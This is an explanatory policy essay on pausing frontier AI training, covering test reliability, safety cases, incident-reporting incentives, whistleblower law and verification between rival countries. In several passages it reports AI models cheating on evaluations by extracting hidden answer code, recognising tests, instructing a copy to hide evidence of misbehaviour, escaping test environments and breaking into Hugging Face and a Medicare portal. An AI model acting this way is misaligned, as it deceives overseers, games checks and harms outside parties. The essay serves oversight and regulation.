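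Testing the flagged models a second time would reduce false alarms. If the second test had the same error rates and made mistakes unrelated to the first test's, the 135 stops would fall to about 42, of which 32 would be correct. But 18 dangerous models would pass instead of 10. The two tests' mistakes would also probably be related, since a model that concealed an ability in one test could do so in the next.

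In practice nobody would have 1,000 cases to learn from. If developers built 20 frontier models a year and the same rates applied, the rule would stop two or three a year, about two of them wrongly, and would miss a dangerous one about every five years. It would take many years to tell from experience how well the test worked.

### Why the measurement is hard

The example assumes that testers can agree on a result, but they could not when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time that people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take people ten hours, not to how long the model can run.

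Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) gave three estimates, each based on a different way of scoring these attempts.

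| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a law stopped work on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Work on Sol could continue under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, but would have to stop under either of the other two methods. Each method is defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but breaking into a test's hidden files is itself a skill that should worry a regulator. Discarding attempts that involve cheating leaves METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

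METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Experts could thus reach a judgement without a usable number from the test. A rule that depends on a number would need a fallback for such cases. If the fallback lets work continue, developers benefit from inconclusive tests. Under OpenAI's 30-minute limit, by contrast, activity stops unless staff can show that the alert is false.

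A wider margin can also make the decision to pause depend less on the scoring method. The upper end of the range around METR's lowest estimate is about 3.5 times the estimate. To be reasonably confident that a model's true horizon is below 40 hours, a regulator would therefore set the trigger at about 11 hours. If horizons double every four months and tests take place every two, the regulator should also allow for 40% growth between tests, which lowers the trigger to about 8 hours. Sol would then trigger a pause under all three scoring methods. METR judged that Sol was not capable enough to automate AI research, so this would be a false alarm if the pause was meant to prevent that.

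Large uncertainty can also arise without cheating. METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

A deeper problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. It could then underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave well only because it expects testers to be watching. METR observed that Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents where the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

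METR found this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators cannot tell from a conventional pre-release test whether such a model behaves better or has learned to hide its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

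Some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026, while staff were trying out a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This is a good reason to let serious incidents, as well as test results, trigger a pause. A pause triggered by an incident still comes after the failure has happened, but it does not depend on testers foreseeing that failure.

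### Showing that work can resume

The simplest condition for restarting after a stop is that the model passes the test it failed. Passing is weak evidence that the dangerous tendency is gone if the developer has been training the model on similar cases, because the model may instead have learned to recognise the test.

OpenAI used a better method when it restored access to its long-task model, replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But this method tests safeguards only against past failures, and OpenAI had paused access because of failures it had not foreseen.

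Other industries deal with this by asking for an argument as well as a test result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Requiring a safety case to end a pause reverses the burden of proof. Before a pause, work continues unless a test reveals danger, but once paused, it stays stopped unless the developer can show that it is safe, so doubt counts against restarting.

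The developer of a model that can copy itself to outside servers might argue that the model has no route to the internet, that a monitor would detect it if the model found one, and that staff would react in time. If these protections fail 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But a model that is good at breaking into networks may also be good at deceiving monitors, and then the true figure could be close to 5%. A reviewer would need to examine the assumption of independence as closely as the three rates.

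OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the proposal covers only training, not deployment inside or outside the company.

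The documents would cover how the company trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Developers would track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels of recognition at which further work would stop. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who did not write the safety case would write a dissenting report looking for flaws in it, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if staff did not acknowledge a priority alert in time. The company would have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone found a new flaw that undermined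 the safety case, such as a security gap. A restarted run could therefore be challenged for as long as training continued.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. That month the company also engaged four outside organisations to complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts is weak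 evidence if monitors cannot detect such reasoning.

OpenAI wants the condition for passing the first shared capability limit to focus on the same question, which it calls monitorability, because, it says, models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If this condition were used to end a pause, a developer might meet it with its current model and then train a successor that doesn't. The developer would therefore need to show monitorability again at intervals during the new training run.

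Only OpenAI's own leaders hold vetoes at the company, and they also want the next model finished. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the developer met clear safety standards. He thinks the safety cases should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

Anthropic's delay of its next model shows the problem with having no such party. The company moved the start of pre-training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and moved dozens of technical staff to that work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough,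 and that outsiders never saw the original date. Anthropic may well apply a demanding standard in January, but it has not given outsiders a standard for judging its decision.

### What happens when the pause ends

Better chips could cause a leap in capabilities when a pause ends, which is known as compute overhang. The leap would be larger if researchers had also kept improving training methods on a small scale. Astral Codex Ten explains that such a leap might be worse than no pause, because gradual progress lets people find and fix problems in relatively simple systems before much stronger ones arrive.

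Suppose that in a year a company's computing power doubles and its methods become three times as efficient. Its training runs can then use six times as much effective compute. If it normally builds three models a year, each uses about 1.8 times the effective compute of the last. After a year's pause, the company could make the sixfold jump in one step. It would then skip the two intermediate models and miss whatever it would have learned from their failures.

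We can learn little about this danger from the short pauses of 2026. At the same rate of progress, OpenAI's two-week halt would hold back a gain of about 7%, and Anthropic's six-week delay about 23%. Neither company stopped all its work. Anthropic continued small-scale research, as Mynavi News notes. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, but planned to use the same base model for further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

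The anonymous researcher thought that a conditional pause would suffer less from this problem, partly because progress would be slower by the time it began. So far, progress has sped up instead. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data in 2026, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Faster underlying progress means a larger jump after a pause of a given length.

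A regulator could restore the intermediate models by lifting the pause in stages, limiting each run's effective compute to a small multiple of the last approved run's, here 1.8 times. Nora Belrose doubted that governments would lift a pause this slowly. She argued that progress in countries outside the pause sets a deadline for ending it, and that as those countries catch up, political pressure makes it hard to lift the restrictions gradually.

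Her deadline can also conflict with the restart condition. If safeguards take 14 months and rivals are 9 months behind, the developer loses its lead before it meets the condition. Continuing the pause may then let a less careful rival move ahead, while ending it would allow a model that nobody has shown to be safe. If the policy doesn't settle this beforehand, the decision will be made under great commercial and military pressure. An international pause would avoid the choice if the rivals joined it.

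### Whether a pause would ever end

In 2023, Matthew Barnett raised the opposite worry, that a pause might never end. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of his argument, moratoria that were supposed to be temporary have become permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. Some regulators have also become so strict that they nearly stopped the activity they regulated, such as building nuclear power plants in the United States. Barnett expected an indefinite AI pause either to collapse, releasing all the held-back progress at once, or to require increasingly harsh international pressure to continue. He was more open to a licensing system.

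A conditional pause is vulnerable to this because it ends only when someone shows that the safeguards are adequate. If nobody ever can, the pause becomes a ban in practice. Some supporters would welcome that, but others would consider it an enormous loss. Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he also thought there was a more than 50% chance that without AI the next century would end in extinction or severe decline. These are personal guesses, but they explain why someone could fear AI and still oppose a pause with no end.

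Manheim came to accept that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe that a policy would last indefinitely once people agreed that it was irrelevant. The anonymous researcher agreed with Barnett that only a global police state could sustain a pause while research and chips kept improving, but thought that governments could restrict research and chips too, much more easily than they could build such a state. Alexander doubted that governments would be willing to enforce restrictions harshly once people could train powerful models on laptops. When he assumed drastic limits on computing power in an online forecasting tool, the arrival of transformative AI moved from 2040 to 2070 at the latest. He was not entirely reassured that a pause would end, since few people a century ago would have believed that California could come close to banning new houses.

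Barnett's examples also apply less well to AI than they appear to. Governments that stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground could keep testing them underground, so they gave up little by keeping the ban. A pause on training frontier models takes away developers' main source of future income, and they will press for it to end from the first day. How long a pause lasts may therefore depend mostly on who has the power to end it. When a company makes that decision itself, as in 2026, it is more likely to end the pause too early. An agency that would be blamed for a disaster but gets no credit for a useful model has reason to end it too late.

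Legislators could guard against an overcautious agency by making each pause expire after, say, six months unless the agency renews it and publishes its reasons. The agency would then have to justify a long pause repeatedly. But expiry also puts the burden of proof back on the agency, and a developer that expects it to back down could spend the six months lobbying instead of building safeguards.

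## Keeping reports honest when a report can cause a stop

An agency that can stop a training run will get most of its information about the run from the developer, because few outsiders see a model before its release. If a report can halt the run, the developer has a reason not to file it. Regulators have the same problem when they ask factories to report their own chemical spills, and economists have worked out when a company that cares only about money will comply.

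### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a model in which an authority catches only some of those who cause harm. They found two advantages. The authority saves money because it need not detect people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. But a company that cares only about money will come forward only if reporting costs it no more than it would expect to lose by staying silent.

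Suppose a stop costs a developer $100 million and the authority discovers 30% of concealed incidents. A developer that reports an incident loses $100 million. One that conceals it has a 30% chance of having to stop anyway and pay a penalty of F million dollars, and otherwise loses nothing. Concealment therefore costs 0.3 × (100 + F) million dollars on average, which is only $30 million if there is no penalty. Reporting costs less than concealment only if the penalty is more than about $233 million.

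The authority could instead give developers that report a milder stop, costing $40 million. A penalty of $33 million for concealment is then enough. In general, reporting pays if

F ≥ R/p − S,

where R is what the stop costs a developer that reports, S is what it costs one that the authority catches, and p is the chance of discovery. The penalty needed, in millions of dollars, depends heavily on p.

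| Chance of discovery | Same stop for everyone | Milder stop for those who report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,900 | 700 |
| 10% | 900 | 300 |
| 30% | 233 | 33 |
| 60% | 67 | none |

At a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty has to be 19 times the cost of the stop, which few legislatures would approve and some developers could not pay. The formula assumes that a company knows its odds and cares only about the average cost. Executives may instead report because they think they should, or conceal because they overestimate their chances of getting away with it.

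A milder stop isn't necessarily less safe. If a developer reports an incident promptly, the agency has some reason to trust its other reports and can stop work on the affected model alone. If the developer hid the incident, inspectors have to find out what else it hid, and more of its work may have to stop while they look. The cost of that wider search could account for the difference between $40 million and $100 million. But the agency can't let a developer resume work on a dangerous model early as a reward for honesty.

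### What developers must report now

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The duty began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a developer withdraw a model from the European market, so a report could contribute to a halt in sales, though not in training.

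California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the report to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. The attorney general can sue over a missed report for at most $1 million, and only if the developer had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

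New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours to report an incident and set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

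Arnold and Llerena of LawAI object that a company often can't tell whether an event meets these conditions until someone has investigated it. They think the purpose of a report is to produce that information. They would require companies to report anything unexpected that shows advanced capability in a dangerous field or a security failure, including events involving unreleased models.

Their broader duty would suit a conditional pause better than the present laws, under which most reports would come after people had been hurt. But a government would then have to distinguish the events that developers report from the much smaller number that start a pause, just as it needs a compute reporting threshold well below its cap. If one report in fifty led to a stop costing $100 million, the average report would cost the developer only $2 million. Developers can often guess which report would lead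 to a stop, though, and they have the most reason to hide that one.

The American penalties are also too small for a law that can stop work. If California gained the power to order a stop costing $100 million and kept its $1 million maximum fine, reporting an incident would cost a company less than concealing it only if the state discovered about 99% of concealed incidents. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. That is well above the fine needed in the example if the chance of discovery is 30%, although a company may expect to pay far less than the maximum.

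### The Medicare files

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI found the incident itself while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he announced the breach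 in New York on 23 September. He called the way OpenAI had given notice "unacceptable" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). OpenAI and the government said they had found no evidence that the agent saw personal records.

The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. A 15-day deadline like California's would have passed at least two weeks earlier, but it would have applied only if the event counted as a critical safety incident.

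Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, but had learned that it is better to share even partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A law can address this cause of delay by requiring a brief notice immediately and a full report later. Arnold and Llerena recommend this approach when a detailed report would interfere with the response.

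Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. In the formula, p was very low, perhaps nearer 5% than 30%, so concealment would have carried little risk. OpenAI reported the incident anyway, though no Australian law required it to. This counts somewhat against the view that companies report only when it benefits them. But the Hugging Face attack had already drawn investigators and journalists to the company, so OpenAI had more reason than usual to expect that someone would find out. The Australian government also could not have stopped OpenAI's training, so the case is weak evidence of what a company would do if its report could lead to a stop.

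The government was responsible for some of the delay. The agency first rated the incident as low-impact, and nine days passed between the email and the call to the prime minister's office. On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to seek a promise that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual agreement. An authority that receives a report may therefore have its own reasons for keeping it quiet. A reporting law needs to name an office with staff on duty and specify when that office must tell others.

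The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and supported mandatory reporting. The government has set up a taskforce and is considering a reporting law. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its review of past runs costs more than $500,000 a day.

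Because of that cost, any deadline that runs from discovery gives developers a reason not to search their records. A developer that never searches will discover nothing and so never break the deadline, while a thorough search costs millions and may find events that stop its work. A government could address this by requiring developers to search. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

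### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the broadcaster KQED. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

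OpenAI therefore disclosed its role about a day after recognising it, much faster than in the Medicare case. It had much less to gain from waiting, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was looking for its source. But OpenAI might have recognised the problem sooner. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May.

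OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Their report of 26 August described the agents' behaviour in detail but left open what OpenAI knew in May and June, which a regulator would most need to know when deciding on a penalty.

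No American reporting law filled the gap. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had doubted in July that the law applied, mainly because an attack with little financial damage and no injuries hardly demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. At the same hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The attorney general is investigating the attack, but OpenAI's training pause in August was voluntary.

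The two cases suggest that p varies widely between incidents. A victim has to notice an intrusion and then trace it to a developer. If half of all victims notice and 60% of those can identify the developer, p is 30%. Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed within days, whereas Services Australia apparently noticed nothing in nearly three months. Journalists can also raise p. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Nobody can calculate the average p from such cases, because they leave out the incidents that companies have kept hidden.

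### Immunity for those who report

American aviation has nearly fifty years' more experience with this problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but the warning had not spread beyond United. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began to offer leniency to people who reported hazards. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power to punish them, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

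NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the violation may still go on record. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

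An AI law could copy much of this, but it would probably work less well. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, so a report about a very capable unreleased model would point to its maker even without a name. Immunity would also remove less of what a developer fears. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it while keeping the power to ground an unsafe type of aircraft, but a developer mainly fears the stop itself. If the agency waives every fine but keeps the full stop, reporting still costs the developer $100 million in the example, and the penalty for concealment has to be $233 million.

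That is a reason to make the stop milder for developers that report, but leniency can also protect reckless ones. Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on stronger isolation for its test systems, which would lower the chance of a serious incident from 60% to 10%. If an incident leads to a stop costing $100 million, the isolation saves $50 million on average, and the developer buys it. If reporting the incident reduces the cost of the stop to $40 million, the isolation saves only $20 million on average. The developer then does better to skip the isolation and promptly report any incident, so the agency receives honest reports but many more incidents occur.

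Legislators could respond by making developers compensate their victims whether or not they report. If compensation averaged $25 million an incident, the isolation would save $32.5 million, so it would be worth buying again. But reporting an incident would cost $65 million instead of $40 million, so the penalty for concealment would have to rise from $33 million to about $92 million.

Another approach is to deny leniency to developers that ignored earlier warnings, much as aviation denies it for deliberate violations. In the Hugging Face case, this would depend on what OpenAI knew before July and what it did about it, but the outside investigators had agreed not to examine either. An agency could apply this exception only if it had the power to demand records and question staff. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers because officials often won't know what details they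 need until after a serious event.

### Who receives the report, and when

NASA's independence encourages pilots to be frank, but some AI reports must reach the body that can order a pause. Aviation treats serious events separately. NASA passes reports of accidents to the authorities with the names attached. An AI law could likewise create a confidential channel for near misses and a compulsory one for a short list of serious events. Developers would be tempted to describe a serious event as a near miss, so the law should say that a confidential report does not satisfy the duty to report serious events.

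California has separated some of these roles. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general brings lawsuits, but neither can order a developer to stop training. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The public can't obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025) and will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. This secrecy makes reporting less risky for a company, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials acted on the reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that leaving reports in a state agency with little authority would impose most of the burden of reporting and bring little of the benefit.

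Scheduled reports can also make developers more honest. If a developer reports only after an incident, regulators can't tell whether its silence means that nothing has happened or that it is hiding something. A fixed deadline requires it to submit something either way. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. If each summary had to list all serious incidents or state that there were none, a developer that wanted to hide one would have to lie in writing. Some companies that would stay silent may not be willing to lie, and a false statement is easier to prove than a failure to recognise that an event was reportable.

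### Employees who know

Employees can raise the chance of discovery more cheaply than inspectors can. Suppose each person who knows of a concealed incident has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If the law protects only five of them and the rest stay silent, the chance is 23%. In the example where everyone faces the same stop, raising the chance from 23% to 64% reduces the necessary penalty from about $342 million to $56 million. The real difference may be smaller, because colleagues tend to share loyalties and fears.

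SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

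Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The legislative analysis shows that contractors lost protection. An engineer who notices something odd while repairing a server may not qualify either, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that outside evaluators have no protection from retaliation, which is a serious omission if their findings can start a pause. To qualify under SB 53, a report must also concern a danger involving at least about fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An employee who knew of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would have to judge whether it revealed a danger on that scale before deciding whether it was safe to report it.

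Legislators also have to decide how an employee's report affects the company's penalty. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, observe that schemes for employees to report misconduct are rare and have no systematic rules for the company's sanctions. If a company could still claim the milder stop after an employee had reported an incident, it would lose little by waiting to see whether anyone reported it. Requiring the company to report first would give its managers more reason to report quickly with each employee who learned of the incident.

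Better whistleblower protection may be politically easier to achieve than a pause. After the midterm elections of November 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin saw signs that large majorities in Congress, possibly large enough to override a presidential veto, might support whistleblower protection for AI staff and mandatory incident reporting to Congress. He was less sure of this than of support for better security against the theft of AI models.

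### Triggers that do not depend on the developer

A developer can report every fact honestly and still dispute what the facts require. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Both sides agreed that the model had reached the high-risk level, but OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework while conceding that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written itself. If such a rule could start a pause, someone other than the developer would have to interpret it.

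An agency could also act on facts reported by someone other than the developer. For example, a law could impose a short provisional stop when an organisation reports an intrusion and an independent investigator traces it to a developer's systems. The developer would then gain nothing by staying silent about an attack that its victim had already reported. SB 53 already lets members of the public report incidents, but the state must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's. A stop based on outside reports would need the investigator's finding, since otherwise a rival could halt a competitor's work with an accusation alone.

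Outside reports would have worked well for the attack on Hugging Face but not at all for the Medicare breach, which the victim learned of only from OpenAI's email. They would also miss an alarming result in an internal test, which may have no victim. To detect such events, an agency needs access to the developer's own records and someone who can read them without relying on the company's summary, such as the embedded evaluators Amodei wants in every frontier company.

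## Checking that a pause is kept

A developer's records matter to its own government and to every rival that has stopped work because it believes others have too. A government that cannot check on its rivals has to guess, and if it wrongly assumes they have stopped, it may lose the race to develop advanced AI. How sure it needs to be depends on how bad it thinks losing would be.

### When a rival will pause

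Carlsmith gives illustrative figures for two countries that could each build superintelligence. A country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds the system first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%.

This comparison of the country's options values extinction at 0, a world order the country leads at 1, and one its rival leads at v. If neither rushes, the resulting order is worth (1 + v)/2. The comparison also assumes that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first, and that a country that rushes while the other pauses always finishes first. At v = 0.5, a pause that both keep is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 to the country. The other values follow in the same way.

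| | v = 0.5, rival pauses | v = 0.5, rival rushes | v = 0.2, rival pauses | v = 0.2, rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0.675 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

In both cases the country does best to copy its rival. Two outcomes are therefore stable, both countries pausing or both rushing, because neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, and warns that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, since a country that expects its rival to rush will rush too. With these figures, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma if v is below about 0.11, meaning that a country considers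 a world led by its rival not much better than extinction.

Now suppose that the rival has promised to pause but may be cheating in secret, with probability q. Pausing is the better choice if

q < (0.45v − 0.05) / (0.25v + 0.2).

At v = 0.5 the limit is about 54%, so the country should pause even if it thinks cheating is about as likely as not. At v = 0.2 the limit is 16%. Countries that fear each other more therefore need much better monitoring, but are also less likely to let each other's inspectors in.

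Monitoring does not have to be perfect. Suppose the country thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will try to cheat, and that a rival caught in time will stop. At v = 0.2, catching 68% of attempts is enough to reduce the chance of undetected cheating to 16%. If the country thinks an attempt is 80% likely, monitoring has to catch 80% of attempts. Monitoring may also discourage attempts, which the calculation leaves out.

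Several of these assumptions are doubtful, including that the two countries are equally likely to win. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. The leader gives up more by pausing, so it needs more assurance. If it would win 80% of the time, its limit at v = 0.5 falls from 54% to about 42%, while its rival's rises to about 74%.

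The example also assumes that the risk of extinction comes only from whichever country finishes first. If both built superintelligence and the two systems failed independently, humanity would have only a 20% chance of surviving. At v = 0.5, rushing alongside a rival would then be worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from letting the rival rush alone. Pausing would be the better choice in every case, so monitoring would hardly matter. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility.

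A government that doubts the danger would shift the result the other way. If it thought that building first carried a 5% risk of extinction, rushing against a paused rival would be worth 0.95, while even a pause that removed all risk would be worth only 0.75 at v = 0.5. Carlsmith accepts that some governments may think this way. No inspection could persuade them to pause, since verification helps governments that already want a pause but fear being cheated.

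### Auditing how companies use their compute

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project want to begin with American companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), they proposed that each company regularly report how it uses its compute and that outside auditors check the reports.

A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, the type of chip and how long it took. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the data and the identity of any AI agent that started the job. The company would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and use a mixture of AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Any work that improved capabilities, however slightly, would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. In the designers' example, such work takes up 66% of a company's compute before pacing begins and 20% afterwards. The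 share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the company can earn more from its existing models while it develops new ones more slowly.

The third step is publication, perhaps every two weeks. In the longer version on their website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each report should include an estimate of its own error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects that the company has classed as something other than capability research. These would be chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that class went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the true share was 2%, the figure would be only 45%, though the chance would soon rise over successive reports. But the auditor would have to recognise such a project as capability research from its description, and no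 sample can include a job that the company never logged.

Dean and Larsen admit their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to keep up would have strong reasons to cheat. They think further measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it claimed. They recommend publishing the reports first as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving them to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect executives who could be punished for a false figure to start checking their own staff.

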